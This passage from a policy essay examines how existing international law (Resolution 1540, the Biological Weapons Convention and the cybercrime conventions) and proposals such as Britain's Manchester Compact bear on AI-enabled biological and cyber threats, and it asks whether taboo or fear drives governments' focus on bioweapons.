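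Russia took a similar position on who should decide. Its deputy ambassador said that states should set controls nationally, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). China was more open to international oversight within a UN framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). The United States, Russia and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could adopt new binding rules on AI only if none of the three voted against them.

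The American position leaves some room for a biological ban, because a promise not to use AI to make biological weapons needs no new organisation. The United States was also proposing an incident channel to China in the same week. Kratsios's objection would apply much more clearly to international inspectors testing American models.

The September meeting was a briefing, where the Council hears speakers and does not normally vote. By late November its members were discussing military AI, and both Guterres and Pakistan insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)).

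### Resolution 1540

The Council already has a binding rule against private weapons of mass destruction. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. The resolution binds every UN member without anyone having to ratify it. States must do three main things:

1. They must not support non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
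2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help others do so.
3. They must control related materials, for example by securing laboratories and checking exports.

A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a biological weapon would break laws that every state should already have. It is less clear whether the chatbot's developer would also break the law. Laws against assisting a crime usually require some knowledge or intent, and a developer whose model answers one harmful question among millions may have neither.

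The resolution's third duty could apply to AI models, but only indirectly. The resolution counts technology as a related material if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. It would require a government to control a powerful biological design tool only if that government had listed the tool. Controls would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

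The Council has acknowledged this general problem without mentioning AI. In 2016 it told the resolution's oversight committee to take account of how non-state actors use rapid advances in science and technology. In 2022 it extended the committee's mandate to 2032. The committee reviews what states report and helps match them with assistance, but it can't punish a state that does nothing. The resolution still doesn't require states to test AI models or mandate safeguards on them.

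A new resolution could add one. It is somewhat encouraging that Pakistan, which also sat on the Council in 2004, voted for Resolution 1540 despite its misgivings about the Council making law for all states. But governments in 2004 knew what a nuclear export control looked like, and they have no similar agreement on what counts as a dangerous AI model.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a member that used AI to design a weapon would already be breaking it. Members must also prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons.

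Amodei's ban would add little to states' existing duties if it were only a promise about weapons. It would matter more if it set out what governments must require of AI companies, such as safeguards against requests for help with pathogens, but that version would be harder to agree on.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Negotiators worked on an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto.

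In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on ways to strengthen it, including compliance, verification and a regular review of new science. AI would be a natural subject for that review. But the group decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up its decisions.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel 2025). Such a system might, for instance, search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of secret weapons work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had already applied machine learning to nuclear proliferation, called the announcement "a welcome and timely move" and said it had long supported using advanced technology this way.

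That would be better at finding a large state programme than a few people in a rented room. It would also use AI to check laboratories, whereas Amodei's second step is to check the AI models. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing in Chan's collection, suggests "societal verification" of leading scientists' activities, which could be more relevant to a skilled individual. Trump's pledge at least shows that he didn't object to every kind of international enforcement. A year later, when he spoke to the same audience about AI, he focused on what he rejected.

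### What exists for cybercrime

Governments have more practical ways to cooperate against cybercrime than against biological weapons, but they have not agreed on a comparable ban. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, and helps their police obtain evidence from one another. The United States is a member, but Russia and China aren't.

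The UN adopted a broader Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after a process that Russia started. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It would give countries outside the Budapest system a common basis for sharing electronic evidence, though human rights groups and technology companies fear that repressive governments would use it for surveillance.

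Both treaties apply regardless of the tool used, so a gang that hacks a hospital with AI agents commits the same crime as one that does it by hand. They also cover programs designed or adapted mainly for committing such offences. An AI tool built for ransomware gangs would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model wouldn't, because most people use it for other purposes.

UN members have also endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. In theory this covers countries that shelter ransomware gangs, but a government may occasionally find a gang useful, and it can say it didn't know the gang was operating there.

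None of these agreements restricts what an AI developer may release, and neither does Resolution 1540 or the Biological Weapons Convention. For both cyber and biological threats, existing law targets the person who does the harm or the state that should have stopped them.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

At the Security Council, British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". In the UK Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without people directing it. He wants other countries to join the compact, which has four parts: human oversight, openness about risks and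 incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are not among the four headings. The independent checks could still cover them, since testers looking for dangerous abilities would probably look for these, as those at Britain's AI Security Institute already do. That depends largely on whether the compact says what the checks must cover.

Britain's choice doesn't follow its own risk register, which scores cyber and CBRN attacks but not loss of control. It makes more sense as diplomacy. China's account of its talks with the United States includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control, and Pakistan put human control first at the Council. The United States objects to global governance, but it has proposed an AI incident channel to China and would find it awkward to vote against human oversight. A compact on misuse would raise the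 question of open-weight models much sooner, and that question would divide the G20.

The broad appeal of human control may also be a weakness, because a government can endorse the phrase without agreeing on which decisions a person must make or how much attention that person must give them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If the negotiations go slowly, Britain may therefore have neither the principles nor the law for some time.

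### Does biology come first because of fear or taboo?

Governments may single out biological weapons because they fear them most, or because they renounced them long ago and can easily do so again. The Seoul statement fits the second explanation better. In it, ministers named biological and chemical weapons together, then cited the treaties that ban them. If they had been ranking threats by the worst possible harm, they would probably have put biological weapons well ahead of chemical ones, since a nerve agent can't spread from person to person.

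The same passage omits cyberattacks, which also fits the taboo explanation. Many governments hack one another for espionage, and some prepare to damage an enemy's infrastructure. They can agree that criminals shouldn't do this, but a ban on using AI for hacking would also cover their own agencies, whereas officially they have no biological weapons programs to give up.

There is also some evidence that fear shaped the list. The Seoul ministers didn't mention nuclear weapons, even though Resolution 1540 forbids non-state actors to have them just as firmly as chemical and biological ones. A taboo alone would have put all three on the list. The ministers may have reasonably judged that the nuclear risk was lower because a chatbot can do little for a terrorist who has no enriched uranium or plutonium, while a pathogen requires no such rare material.

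Governments also dropped the subject of biological weapons in Paris and New Delhi despite the taboo against them. The Biological Weapons Convention had as much support in those years as in 2024. An existing ban makes agreement easier, but the host still has to want the subject on the agenda.

Governments' spending suggests that taboo drives the talks more than fear of biological attack does. They have maintained the ban for half a century without building a way to verify it, and the convention has only a handful of permanent staff. If fear were the main driver, governments would probably put more money into verification and press harder for worldwide screening of DNA orders. Without either verification funding or screening, a ban on AI-made biological weapons would mostly restate what states have already promised.
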